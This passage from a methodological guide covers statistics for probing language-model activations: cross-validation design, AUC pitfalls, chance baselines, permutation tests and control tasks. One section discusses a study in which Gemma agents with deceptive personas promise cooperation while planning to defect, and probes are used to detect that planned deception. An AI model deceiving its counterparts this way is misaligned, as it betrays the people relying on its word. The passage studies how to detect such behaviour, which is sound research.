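Nested cross-validation avoids this. In ordinary cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into folds, trains the probe on all but one, scores it on the remaining fold, and repeats until every fold has been the test set. The nested version runs a second, inner cross-validation within each training portion to choose the penalty, so the outer test fold doesn't affect the choice. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) uses this design to predict whether a model's answer is correct, based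 on measurements of how strongly various personas are active. It uses five inner folds to choose among ten penalties and five outer folds to compute the score.

Ye and colleagues chose the penalty for their role probes by trying values from 0.0001 to 1,000. They don't say which data they used to compare those values. The choice of data probably had little effect on their scores, since they had 1.28 million tokens and tried only a few values, but readers can't check this.

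The simplest way to avoid the problem is to fix *C* in advance, as the 30-persona study did, but a poorly chosen *C* can make a probe look worse than it should. In that study, the score on Llama barely changed when *C* was set to 0.1, 1 and 10 (0.970, 0.972 and 0.972). But Llama had the highest score of the models, and the check would have been more useful on Qwen, where there was more room to improve.

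### Keeping groups together

Assigning individual tokens to folds at random puts tokens from the same conversation in both the training and test data. A persona label stays the same throughout a conversation, so a probe can predict it from features specific to that conversation. Grouped cross-validation prevents this by keeping all tokens from a conversation in the same fold.

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of split. They trained small transformers to follow links between 16 numbered nodes. Each prompt contained a list of links followed by five questions, each with its own starting node. The linear probes predicted which of the 16 nodes a walk would reach after a given number of steps. In an early version, they split 25,000 questions at random, with 80% for training. Under that split, about 99.8% of the test questions would share a prompt with at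 least one training question. In the later version, they put 4,000 whole prompts in the training set and 1,000 in the test set.

The leak was probably harmless in this case. On an untrained model, probes with the random split stayed within 0.008 of chance. The five questions mostly start from different nodes and therefore have different answers, so recognising the prompt doesn't reveal the label, though it would with persona labels.

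What counts as a group depends on the claim. To claim that a persona is decodable in new conversations of the same kind, it is enough to avoid splitting any conversation between the training and test sets. A claim about new topics requires holding out all the conversations on a topic. A claim about the persona itself, rather than the wording of its system prompt, requires several wordings per persona, with some held out. Broader claims leave fewer independent groups, so the score is less precise. *Leveraging Dual-Process Theory for Multimodal Multiparty Turn-Taking Prediction* (2026), which predicts when people in a group conversation will speak, combines grouping with nesting. Each of seven conversational groups is used in turn as the test set, and the settings are chosen using only the other six.

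### Accuracy, AUC and the confusion matrix

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe classifies correctly, so a probe can raise it by favouring common classes. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by computing accuracy within each class and averaging the results. With five roles, a probe that always predicts "assistant" scores 100% on that class and 0% on the other four, so its balanced accuracy is 20% however common assistant messages are.

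Accuracy also depends on which cases count. The turn-taking study tested a system that detected changes of speaker in recordings and named the person who spoke next. The best version named that person correctly 87.1% of the time, but its F1 was only 0.481 when the measure also required it to detect the change of speaker.

A confusion matrix counts how often the probe predicted each class for each true class. Suppose a test set has 100 messages from each of five roles. The probe labels every system message correctly and assigns each of the other messages at random to one of the four non-system roles.

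| True role | Predicted system | Predicted user | Predicted reasoning | Predicted assistant | Predicted tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Assistant | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Tool | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The probe classifies 200 of 500 messages correctly, an accuracy of 40% where guessing would give 20%. Balanced accuracy is also 40%, because the classes are equally common. With 500 independent messages, this result could not plausibly be luck, yet the probe can't distinguish user messages from tool messages. A different probe could also reach 40% by classifying 40 messages correctly in every role and spreading its errors evenly, and it would have some information about all five roles. Only the confusion matrix distinguishes the two probes.

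Many papers report the AUC instead of accuracy. For more than two classes, the usual version is the macro one-versus-rest AUC. It treats each class in turn as positive and the others as negative, ranks the examples by the probability the probe gives to that class, with ties counting half, and averages the resulting AUCs. A single softmax probe is enough to compute it, without separate yes/no classifiers. In the earlier example, a softmax probe's probability for the middle class peaks at 0, so that class gets an AUC of 1.

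The macro AUC also fails to show that the probe recognises only system messages. The AUC for "system" is 1. For "user", a quarter of the non-members are system messages, which the probe always ranks below user messages. It ranks the other three quarters at chance, so the AUC is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. The AUC is the same for reasoning, assistant and tool. The average over the five roles is 0.70, which many readers would take to mean that the probe is moderately successful on every role.

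### Thirty personas in three models

The 30-persona study, *When Cosine Similarity Fails* for short, is a useful example of all these choices. Sun, Lu and colleagues at LinkedIn wrote 30 characters by hand, each with a system prompt and a short backstory. The characters varied in formality, expertise, emotion and professional domain. They held four conversations each on five topics, including a hobby, financial advice and emotional support, with 15 assistant turns per conversation. That made 600 conversations for each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B.

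The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began its reply. They did this at six layers per model, from about a quarter of the way up the network to near the top. The probe was a 30-class softmax model with *C* = 1 and scaling fitted on the training fold only. They split the data in half by dialogue, with two of the four conversations for each persona and topic in each half. They trained on one half and tested on the other, then swapped the halves. Repeating this with five different splits changed the scores by no more than 0.005.

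They compared the probe with a simpler method, which predicts the persona by a vote among the ten training activations with the highest cosine similarity to the new one. They also ran this vote after reducing the activations to ten dimensions, using either the ten directions that matter most in the trained probe's weights or principal component analysis (PCA). PCA uses no labels and finds the directions along which the activations vary most. The table gives the macro AUC at the deepest layer they probed in each model.

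| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Cosine neighbours, all dimensions | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Cosine neighbours, ten probe directions | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Cosine neighbours, ten PCA directions | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |
| Linear probe, shuffled labels | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The persona is linearly decodable in all three models, but cosine similarity picks up much less of it. The likely reason is that cosine similarity treats every direction alike, and most of the variation between activations has nothing to do with the persona. The PCA result supports this, since the ten directions of greatest variation did worse than the full activations. (A later section returns to how PCA can discard a signal.)

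Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Ten neighbours can vote for at most ten of the 30 personas, so at least 20 tie at zero, and ties pull an AUC towards 0.5. The scoring can't explain the whole gap, because the vote in the ten probe directions has the same limitation and scores much higher.

The benefit of the probe directions didn't carry over to a simpler task. On 1,000 single sentences with five levels of sentiment, switching to the probe's directions changed the neighbours' score by −0.024, +0.013 and −0.063 in the three models. On the personas' five emotions, the same switch raised the score by 0.095, 0.130 and 0.154. The researchers note that the two tasks also differ in sample size and in whether the examples are independent.

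The study also set limits in advance on how much its results could change over a conversation, and it reports where it exceeded them. The limit was 0.03 for the change in the neighbours' AUC within the ten probe directions. Between the first and fifteenth turns, this AUC fell from 0.942 to 0.871 in Llama and from 0.734 to 0.675 in Mistral, and both drops exceeded the limit. It stayed at 0.643 in Qwen.

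The amount of data also affects a probe's score. When the researchers cut the five-emotion task from about 9,000 activations to 1,000, the linear probe's AUC fell from 0.976 to 0.925 in Llama, from 0.815 to 0.697 in Mistral and from 0.766 to 0.622 in Qwen. The lower scores for Qwen and Mistral may therefore partly reflect too few examples, and don't show that those models represent personas less clearly.

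### How many personas does an AUC of 0.733 identify?

The study doesn't report 30-way accuracy or a confusion matrix, and the AUC can't replace them. If the 30 personas fall into equal groups of size *s*, a probe that always identifies the right group but guesses at random within it has an accuracy of 1/*s* and a macro AUC of 1 − (*s* − 1)/58.

| What the probe recognises | Accuracy | Macro AUC |
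|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 15 | 6.7% | 0.759 |
| Five groups of 6 | 16.7% | 0.914 |
| Ten groups of 3 | 33.3% | 0.966 |
| Fifteen pairs | 50.0% | 0.983 |

If the personas split evenly into formal and informal, a probe that could only tell the two groups apart would beat Qwen's 0.733. A probe that recognised eight personas perfectly and guessed among the other 22 would score about 0.73, with an accuracy of 30%. Even Llama's 0.972 could come from a probe that only narrows the choice to two or three similar characters.

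Near the top of the scale, a small difference in ranking score can also mean a large difference in accuracy. *Subject-Invariant Cross-Modal Decoding of Perceived Speech from Brain Recordings* (2026) matches brain recordings to the speech a person was hearing. Its ranking score, which measures how highly the correct answer ranked, was 93.4% (chance is 50%), but the correct answer came first only 43.5% of the time. The ranking score was 1.7 points higher than that of the best earlier method, and the share of correct first choices was 10.6 points higher.

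Sun and colleagues grouped their personas by similar surface tone to allow checks for shortcuts, but they didn't use these groups in the main results. A confusion matrix arranged by group would show whether the probe's errors are between characters who sound alike.

Splitting the data by dialogue stops the probe from recognising a particular conversation, and because every persona discusses all five topics equally often, the topic alone doesn't reveal the persona. But each persona's system prompt appears in both halves of the data, and so does every combination of persona and topic. The probe could therefore score well by detecting a few distinctive words of the system prompt, or by learning unrelated cues for the same persona on different topics, such as money and hobbies. Holding out one topic at a time would test for topic-specific cues using the existing 600 dialogues. Testing for reliance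 on the prompt's wording would require new dialogues, with several differently worded system prompts for each persona.

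## Chance levels and what each baseline rules out

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained softmax probes on the last layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The probes predicted five kinds of label for words and phrases, including semantic role (who did what to whom). The table compares the probes' accuracy with three baselines. For the "randomised" column, the researchers trained the same probe on a copy of GPT-2 with randomly reset weights.

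| Label (number of classes) | One divided by the number of classes | Most frequent class | Randomised GPT-2 | Trained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (48) | 2.1% | 12.6% | 38.8% | 89.6% |
| Phrase type (30) | 3.3% | 35.7% | 42.7% | 71.3% |
| Entity type (18) | 5.6% | 15.9% | 29.8% | 87.8% |
| Semantic role (66) | 1.5% | 33.4% | 48.0% | 77.4% |
| Same referent or not (2) | 50.0% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 81.2% |

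The 77.4% score for semantic roles is about 50 times the rate of uniform guessing. But always answering with the most common role would score 33.4%, and an untrained network scores 48.0%, so about 29 points depend on GPT-2's training. The score in the last row is 31 points above chance but only three points above always giving the same answer.

### Guessing, and chance levels below one in *K*

The weakest baseline is 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes. Accuracy above 1/*K* rules out uniform guessing, but a probe trained on uninformative activations tends to predict the most frequent class, which also beats 1/*K* when the classes are unbalanced. Accuracy above the most-frequent-class baseline rules out that strategy too.

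Cross-validation can push the chance level below 1/*K*. For example, a researcher might have 100 messages, 20 from each of five roles, and use leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests the probe on one message at a time after training it on the other 99. If the activations contain no information about the role, the probe learns only the class frequencies. Holding out a user message leaves 19 user messages and 20 from every other role in the training set, so the probe predicts one of the other roles and is wrong. This happens for all 100 messages, so the accuracy is 0%, compared with a 1/*K* of 20%.

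Under leave-one-out cross-validation, a strong penalty on a softmax probe's weights can push both accuracy and AUC below chance. The penalty shrinks the weights towards zero but leaves the constants free to match the class frequencies in the training set, so the probe nearly ignores the activations. Suppose there are ten positive and ten negative examples, and the weights shrink all the way to zero. The probe then gives each held-out positive example a 9/19 probability of being positive, and each held-out negative example 10/19. Every positive example ranks below every negative one, so the AUC over all the held-out examples is 0.

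Persona labels can cause the same problem, since each conversation belongs to one persona. If a researcher holds out one conversation at a time, that conversation's persona is always slightly rarer in the training data than the others. Holding out equal numbers of conversations from every persona fixes this. The 30-persona study split its data that way, and its shuffled-label scores were 0.500.

A probe can be biased toward scores below 1/*K* even when the classes are equally frequent. Suppose ten messages mention invoices, two from each role, and both user messages end up in the test set. The training data then contain invoices in every role except "user", so a probe that overfits will learn that invoices count against "user" and get both test messages wrong. A score somewhat below 1/*K* is therefore not evidence of a hidden signal, and a score of exactly 1/*K* may be slightly better than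 the procedure would produce on noise.

### How far luck can carry a score

A single score can be well above the correct chance level by luck. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, generated 100 data sets of random noise, divided each into arbitrary classes and cross-validated several standard classifiers on them. With small samples, two-class accuracy reached 70% or more.

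One remedy they describe is the binomial formula. If each of *n* predictions is right with probability 1/*K*, the probability of at least *z* correct predictions is

P(*z*) = Σᵢ₌*z*ⁿ (*n* choose *i*) (1/*K*)ⁱ (1 − 1/*K*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

The table gives the accuracy that a probe has to exceed for significance at the 5% level.

| Test examples | Four classes (1/*K* = 25%) | Eight classes (1/*K* = 12.5%) |
|---|---|---|
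| 20 | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| 40 | 37.5% | 22.5% |
| 100 | 32.0% | 18.0% |
| 200 | 30.0% | 16.5% |

A score that only matches the threshold could still be due to chance. With 20 examples and four classes, random guessing gets eight or more right about 10% of the time and nine or more about 4% of the time.

The formula assumes the predictions are independent and each is correct with a known probability. Cross-validation breaks the first assumption because the folds share most of their training data, and it can break the second in the way described above. *MVPA 7*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health, therefore recommends the binomial test for scores obtained without cross-validation and a permutation test for cross-validated scores. *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories* uses the binomial threshold anyway, and says it needs at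 least 100 samples to agree with permutation testing.

At 100 samples, the binomial formula understates the uncertainty in a score. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) compared cross-validated accuracy on simulated data with accuracy on 10,000 new examples. With 100 samples, the two could differ by about 10 points in either direction, while the binomial formula gives about 7. Error bars based on the spread between folds were even narrower, at best 0.7 times as wide as they should have been.

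When test examples are dependent, a probe's accuracy must exceed chance by a much larger margin to be significant. Suppose a probe for five roles classifies 5,000 tokens from ten conversations of 500 tokens each, and its successes on any two tokens from the same conversation have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 499 × 0.1 = 50.9, so the 5,000 tokens give about as much precision as 98 independent ones. The 95% margin around the chance level of 20% grows from about 1 percentage point to about 8.

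A researcher's choice of analysis settings can also push a score above chance. Varoquaux used brain scans of a person looking at faces and places, and swapped the labels in every second session so that the expected accuracy was 50%. With all 12 sessions, almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, smoothing and feature selection scored between 44% and 52%. With six sessions, scores went up to 57%, and with four, up to 71%. Researchers who train probes have a similar choice of penalties, token positions and layers.

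### A classifier that sees only the text

For persona and role labels, a surface-text baseline, meaning a classifier trained on the input alone, is often the most revealing comparison.

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* includes an unusually direct comparison of planned and accidental defection. Two copies of Gemma-3-12B played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. Each player had a hidden persona (neutral, benevolent or deceptive) and could send messages. Random noise flipped the chosen move in 10% of cases. Among rounds in which a deceptive player promised cooperation, the probe had to distinguish those where the player had planned to defect from those where it had chosen to cooperate but noise flipped its move.

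The activation probe on layer 32 of 48 reached an AUC of 1.00. A classifier given the contents of the prompt as variables, such as the persona, the round number, the recent moves and both players' defection rates, reached 0.76 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.89). A classifier on the words of the message reached 0.65 (0.51 to 0.77). For all three, cross-validation kept each game within a single fold. The persona is the same in both kinds of round, so it can't explain the probe's result. The variables in the prompt explain only part of it.

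It is less clear whether the result reveals hidden intentions, because the probe read the activation at the token where the model declares its move. If that token is the word "Cooperate" or "Defect", the label is the word itself, and a classifier given that one word would also score 1.00, so the text baseline should have included the declaration. If it is the token just before, the activation has to contain the move because the model is about to write it. The probe then shows that the model has settled on a move by the time it writes it down, but showing a plan would require a probe at an earlier token.

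Only 25 of the 1,261 rounds were cases of intended cooperation, so the sample is also smaller than it looks. When the researchers shuffled the labels within folds, the probe's AUC was 0.39, which they treat as chance. With so few cases in the smaller class, the AUC of a classifier that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.06, even if the rounds are independent. An AUC of 0.39 is therefore just within two standard errors of 0.5, while 1.00 is far outside that range.

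The prompt-fields design would suit a probe for many personas or agents, though it tests only the variables the researcher thought of. A text classifier that reads the whole prompt is worth adding because it may find wording the researcher overlooked. No text baseline can show that a label is absent from the text, since a more powerful classifier might still find it.

### The embedding layer

Running the same probe on layer 0 tests whether the label comes from the token's identity. If a persona probe scores as well there as in the middle of the network, the layers in between have added nothing that a linear probe can detect. This baseline is weaker than a text classifier in one respect, because a token's embedding contains no information about the surrounding words.

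Experimental design can make a token-embedding baseline unnecessary. In the role experiments by Ye and colleagues, every passage appeared in all five roles, so its token embeddings were identical across the classes and a probe on them could do no better than chance.

For most other labels, a probe can score well using the embeddings alone. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, probed ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, which preceded transformers. They compared its embedding layer with its first trained layer, and with a version in which random matrices replaced all the weights above the embeddings. Their probe was a small neural network, not a linear probe.

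| Label | Embedding layer | Random layer above the embeddings | Trained first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 80.9% | 90.3% | 94.0% |
| Entity type | 92.3% | 93.5% | 95.0% |
| Semantic role | 81.1% | 84.4% | 91.9% |

For grammatical relations, such as whether a word is the subject of a verb, ELMo's trained layer improves on the embeddings by 13.1 points. A random layer gains 9.4 of those points, probably because it mixes in information about neighbouring words that the probe can use, so most of the improvement doesn't show that ELMo learned grammar. For semantic roles, the random layer gains only 3.3 of 10.8 points, so most of the improvement depends on training.

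### Models with random weights

A random-weights baseline rules out the explanation that the architecture alone carries the label to the activation. Attention with random weights still moves some information between tokens, so a persona's name in the prompt can affect the activations of later tokens even in an untrained network.

Researchers who use a random model as a baseline have to decide whether to randomise its embeddings along with its layers. Voita and Titov kept the trained embeddings, and their random model scored 84.4% on semantic roles. Li, Cotterell and Sachan randomised everything, and theirs scored 48.0%. The models and probes also differ, so the embeddings may not account for the whole gap. Comparing a trained model with the first kind of baseline measures what the trained layers add to the embeddings, while comparing it with the second also counts what the embeddings themselves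 learned, including the meanings of single words.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this baseline into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" regions because they hadn't corrected for the number of places they checked. The paper argues that methods for explaining neural networks have a similar problem, and that a finding on a trained network should be compared with the same analysis on many randomised copies. Its three probing experiments each used 100 such copies, with ten-fold cross-validation.

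The first experiment probed BERT, a language model from 2018, for whether a film review was positive or negative. The researchers averaged the activations over the tokens in each of 1,000 sentences and trained a linear probe on these averages at every layer. The probes on the trained model all did much better than random guessing, but none differed significantly from the probes on the randomised models, though the gap grew towards the later layers.

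This failure is surprising because sentiment is an easy label, but the sample size may partly explain it. BERT's activations have 768 entries, and each fold left 900 sentences for training. By Cover's formula, a linear classifier with 768 inputs can fit almost any two-class labelling of 900 points, so the probe's held-out accuracy was probably noisy. More sentences might have revealed a difference between the trained model and the random ones.

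In the second experiment, a probe predicted parts of speech from BERT's activations on single tokens, using 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers. The layers scored much higher than always guessing the most common tag, but only the middle layers were significantly better than the randomised models, and by a much smaller margin.

For geography, the researchers used Pythia-160m, a small open language model, and predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations on their names. This time they randomised the layers and kept the embeddings. They scored the probe by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that it explains. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones and ended about 25 standard deviations above them.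 So the trained model builds or preserves geographical structure, but much of what an ordinary probe would have found was already in the embeddings.

The paper warns against reading a failed test as a sign that the information is missing. The test measures how much the trained model improves on randomised ones. BERT's early and late layers contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers, so the randomised models have it too. Similarly, if a trained model and a randomised one both scored 90% on 30 personas, the persona would be decodable from the trained model, but the score would be no evidence that training contributed.

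Besides randomising every weight, the paper suggests resetting one block of layers, using a partly trained checkpoint, shuffling the labels, or rotating the activations at random. But rotation is useless for checking a linear probe's score. If *R* is a rotation, then *w* · *Rx* = (*R*ᵀ*w*) · *x*, so the probe can undo it by rotating its weights. This doesn't change the length of the weight vector, so the L2 penalty stays the same. The score will be identical unless the researcher rescales the entries after rotating.

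### Control tasks

A control task keeps the activations and changes the labels, unlike the comparisons so far, which change the probe's input. It measures how much the probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the idea in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, so "run" might be labelled an adjective everywhere. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

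A control task has a rule that carries over to new sentences, so a probe can score far above chance on it. If the labels of single examples are shuffled instead, there is no rule to learn, and no probe can predict them better than chance on held-out data. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The results for the first layer of ELMo were as follows:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
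|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network gains 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the made-up one, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the probe during training and was the usual way to restrain it, did not reliably help.

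Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses word identity to predict the tag.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan object that control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. Their linear probe scored 48.8% on control tags with the trained GPT-2 and 35.8% with the randomised one. They also tested a method that replaces the probe with a learned prefix to the prompt. It had the worst selectivity of their three methods, but it was the best when judged on the randomised model, where it scored barely above always guessing the most frequent class.

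The objection is right, and Hewitt and Liang's results support it. With the same linear probe, the control score (accuracy minus selectivity) is 75.7% for an untrained network on top of ELMo's embeddings, 71.2% for the first trained layer and 65.2% for the second. Their explanation of the layer comparison depends on this variation. Selectivity therefore describes a probe together with a set of activations, which makes it a fair way to choose between probes on the same activations but a poor way to rank models.

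Belinkov also argues that control tasks suit labels attached to single words and are hard to extend to properties of whole sentences. Control tasks require a unit that recurs, so that the probe has something to memorise. In persona studies, the persona itself can be that unit. Pimentel and colleagues proposed an alternative that compares the information in the activations before and after applying a function to them, but it later turned out to be almost equivalent to control tasks.

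Suppose a probe predicts which of five emotions each of 30 characters has. A researcher could randomly assign the characters to five groups and retrain the probe to predict the group. If it did as well on the random groups as on the emotions, it may have learned only which label goes with each character. This control doesn't work when the label is the persona itself. Shuffling the names of the 30 personas keeps the same conversations together in each class, so the probe would score the same as before. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, would be zero however well the activations represented the personas.

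### Description length

Voita and Titov wanted to account for the effort needed to extract the labels without using a separate made-up task. They measured how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Fewer bits indicate a more regular relation between activations and labels.

One version, the online code, needs only an ordinary probe. The sender transmits the first block of *t*₁ labels without a prediction, at log₂ *K* bits each. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next, where each label takes −log₂ *p* bits and *p* is the probability the probe gave the correct class. They retrain on all the labels sent so far before each new block, until every label has been sent.

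Suppose 40 messages come from five roles. Encoding the roles of the first ten with a uniform code takes 10 × 2.32 = 23.2 bits. If a probe trained on those ten gives the correct role a probability of 0.5, the next ten add 10 bits. If the probe trained on 20 messages gives it 0.9, the last 20 add 3 bits, for a total of 36.3. A second probe that still gives every role a probability of 0.2 after ten messages, but also reaches 0.9 after 20, takes 49.5 bits. Both probes end with the same accuracy, but the second needed more data to reach it.

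The other version, the variational code, counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights as well as the labels, so a complicated probe makes the message longer. The two versions gave similar results in the experiments.

The clearest evidence for using code length comes from ELMo's embedding layer. A neural-network probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on the random control tags, so the control tags seemed better represented. The online code took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the control tags. Across ten probe designs on this layer, accuracy was higher for the control tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Code length also separated trained from random layers more clearly. For semantic roles, accuracy was 91.9% on the trained layer and 84.4% on the random one, while the online codes were 212 and 365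 kilobits.

Description-length probes are still in use, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same two ways of computing the code. Control tasks and description length both address memorisation by the probe, a problem that was worst for neural-network probes and has become less pressing with the move to linear ones. A linear probe can still memorise a good deal, as its 71.2% accuracy on random tags shows. For persona and role probes, the easiest lesson to apply is to report the score at several training-set sizes. In the 30-persona study, for example, using fewer activations hurt the emotion probe much more on Qwen than on Llama, which a score at one sample size can't show.

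## The permutation test step by step

A permutation test measures the chance level instead of deriving it from a formula. The researcher shuffles the labels, which breaks any link between them and the activations, then runs the whole analysis again and records the score. Several hundred repeats give the range of scores to expect when the labels and activations are unrelated. Golland and Fischl applied the idea to classifiers of medical scans in 2003, because they had few scans and very many measurements from each. Probes on activations with 4,096 entries also have few examples relative to the number of measurements.

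### The procedure

The null hypothesis is that labels and activations are independent. If so, the labels are exchangeable, meaning that every assignment of the same labels to the same activations was equally likely. The score for the real labelling should then be similar to the scores for the other assignments.

1. Choose the statistic, such as balanced accuracy under five-fold cross-validation, before seeing any results.
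2. Run the complete analysis with the real labels and call the score *T*.
3. Shuffle the labels among the examples, leaving the activations alone. The class sizes stay the same.
4. Run the complete analysis on the shuffled labels, including every step that used the real ones, and record the score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are *B* shuffled scores.
6. Compute *p* = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as *T*) / (*B* + 1).

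Most mistakes happen in step 4. Fitting the probe, scoring it and choosing the penalty all use the labels. Choosing between raw and standardised activations also uses them if the researcher kept whichever scored better. So does dividing the data into folds if the researcher balanced the folds by class, which is why Alve (2026) draws new folds for every shuffle in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*.

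The language model has to run only once, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the activations, but refitting the probe can still be slow. With the real labels and 999 shuffles, five outer folds, and a nested search over eight penalties with five inner folds, the test takes 1,000 × 5 × (8 × 5 + 1) = 205,000 fits. Ridge regression, a linear probe that minimises squared error, is much faster. With a fixed penalty and fixed folds, its predictions are linear in the labels, so the researcher can compute one matrix and multiply it by each shuffled set of labels. *Excess Separability* (2026) estimates that 1,000 shuffles at each of 24 layers would take seconds on a laptop this way. The shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression.

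The test works with any statistic, including one with no obvious chance level. In *Same Evidence, Different Target*, Kong and Li (2026) trained linear probes on three language models to predict whether a piece of evidence supports a causal claim, counts against it, leaves it unresolved or concerns a different question. The test set had no unresolved cases, so neither 1/4 nor 1/3 is clearly the right chance level for balanced accuracy. They also counted how many pairs of prompts with the same evidence but different questions a probe classified entirely correctly. The probes reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.66 and got 18 to 21 of the 49 pairs right. In all three models, both results exceeded the null from 1,000 shuffles.

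Suppose a researcher has 50 messages from each of four roles (system, user, assistant and tool), all from different conversations, and the probe's balanced accuracy is 34%. Over 999 shuffles, the scores average 25% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and four of them are 34% or higher. Then *p* = (1 + 4) / (999 + 1) = 0.005. If roles and activations were independent, a score this high would occur about once in 200 tries, but the probe still misclassifies about two thirds of the messages.

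### Why one is added, and how many shuffles to run

Many researchers leave out the added ones and divide the number of shuffled scores that reach *T* by *B*. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this makes false positives too common. Under the null hypothesis, the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 scores. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, the uncorrected formula gives a significant result whenever at most one shuffled score reaches *T*, which happens 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. The corrected formula counts the real labelling as one of the possible shuffles, so the result is significant only when the real score is above all 20 shuffled scores. This happens 1 time in 21, or 4.8% of the time. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives a proof and the conditions it needs.

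The error matters most when a researcher runs many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a *p* of exactly zero, which remains significant after any correction for multiple testing.

With the corrected formula, the smallest possible *p* is 1/(*B* + 1), which is 0.05 for 19 shuffles, 0.01 for 99 and 0.001 for 999. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), which tests probes on networks trained on brain recordings, reports one probe with an AUC of 0.793, while 100 shuffles averaged 0.502 with a standard deviation of 0.010. The real score was about 29 standard deviations above the shuffled mean, but *p* was 0.0099, the lowest value 100 shuffles can give. A *p*-value at this minimum depends only on the number of shuffles, so it can't be used to compare results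 between studies that used different numbers.

The *p*-value is also uncertain because it comes from a random sample of shuffles. In the four-role example, four high scores out of 999 are compatible with a true probability from about 0.001 to 0.010. This uncertainty doesn't matter when the threshold is 0.05, but it would if the threshold were 0.005. The researcher should fix the number of shuffles in advance, since adding more until *p* drops below the threshold would produce extra false positives.

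### Ways to get the null wrong

With a single split into training and test data, one can fit the probe once on the real labels and shuffle only the test labels. This is a valid test of that one fitted probe. It fails under cross-validation, because each label is used for testing in one fold and for training in the others. *Cross-validation and permutations in MVPA*, a simulation study from 2021, found that rerunning the entire cross-validation on each shuffled data set was the only valid strategy.

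Shuffling the labels only at scoring leaves out the variation from refitting the probe, so the null tends to be too narrow. If it were 30% too narrow, a test at the 5% level would give false positives about 12% of the time. The null can also have the wrong centre. In the earlier leave-one-out example with five roles, the true chance level was 0%, but scoring the same predictions against shuffled labels would give 20% on average.

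Some studies shuffle only the training labels. Kong and Li did this with a fixed test set and refitted the probe after each shuffle, which is valid. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles the labels separately for each training fold, so one example can have different labels in different folds, which never happens in the real analysis. *MVPA permutation schemes* (2013) compares relabelling each fold independently with relabelling the whole data set once before cross-validation, and finds that they often give different *p*-values. Relabelling the whole data set once is the safer default because it keeps more of the structure of the real data.

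Another mistake is to tune the analysis on the real labels and then reuse those settings on the shuffled labels. Alve simulated 40 participants with no real difference between the classes and tested at the 5% level. The table shows how often the test gave a false positive when the researcher chose among one, four or eight candidate analyses.

| Candidate analyses | Winner kept for all shuffles | Search repeated in every shuffle |
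|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| 8 | 24.0% | 4.0% |

Each rate comes from only 25 to 30 simulated data sets, so the exact values are rough, but the search clearly inflated the score even though there was no signal. With eight candidates, repeating the search for every shuffle raised the average shuffled AUC from 0.479 to 0.557. The frozen version left this inflation out of the null. Choosing a penalty by nested cross-validation should inflate the score far less, but the choice should still be repeated for every shuffle. Kong and Li avoided the issue in their main analysis by fixing the penalty beforehand. In a version where they tuned it, they repeated the tuning for every shuffle.

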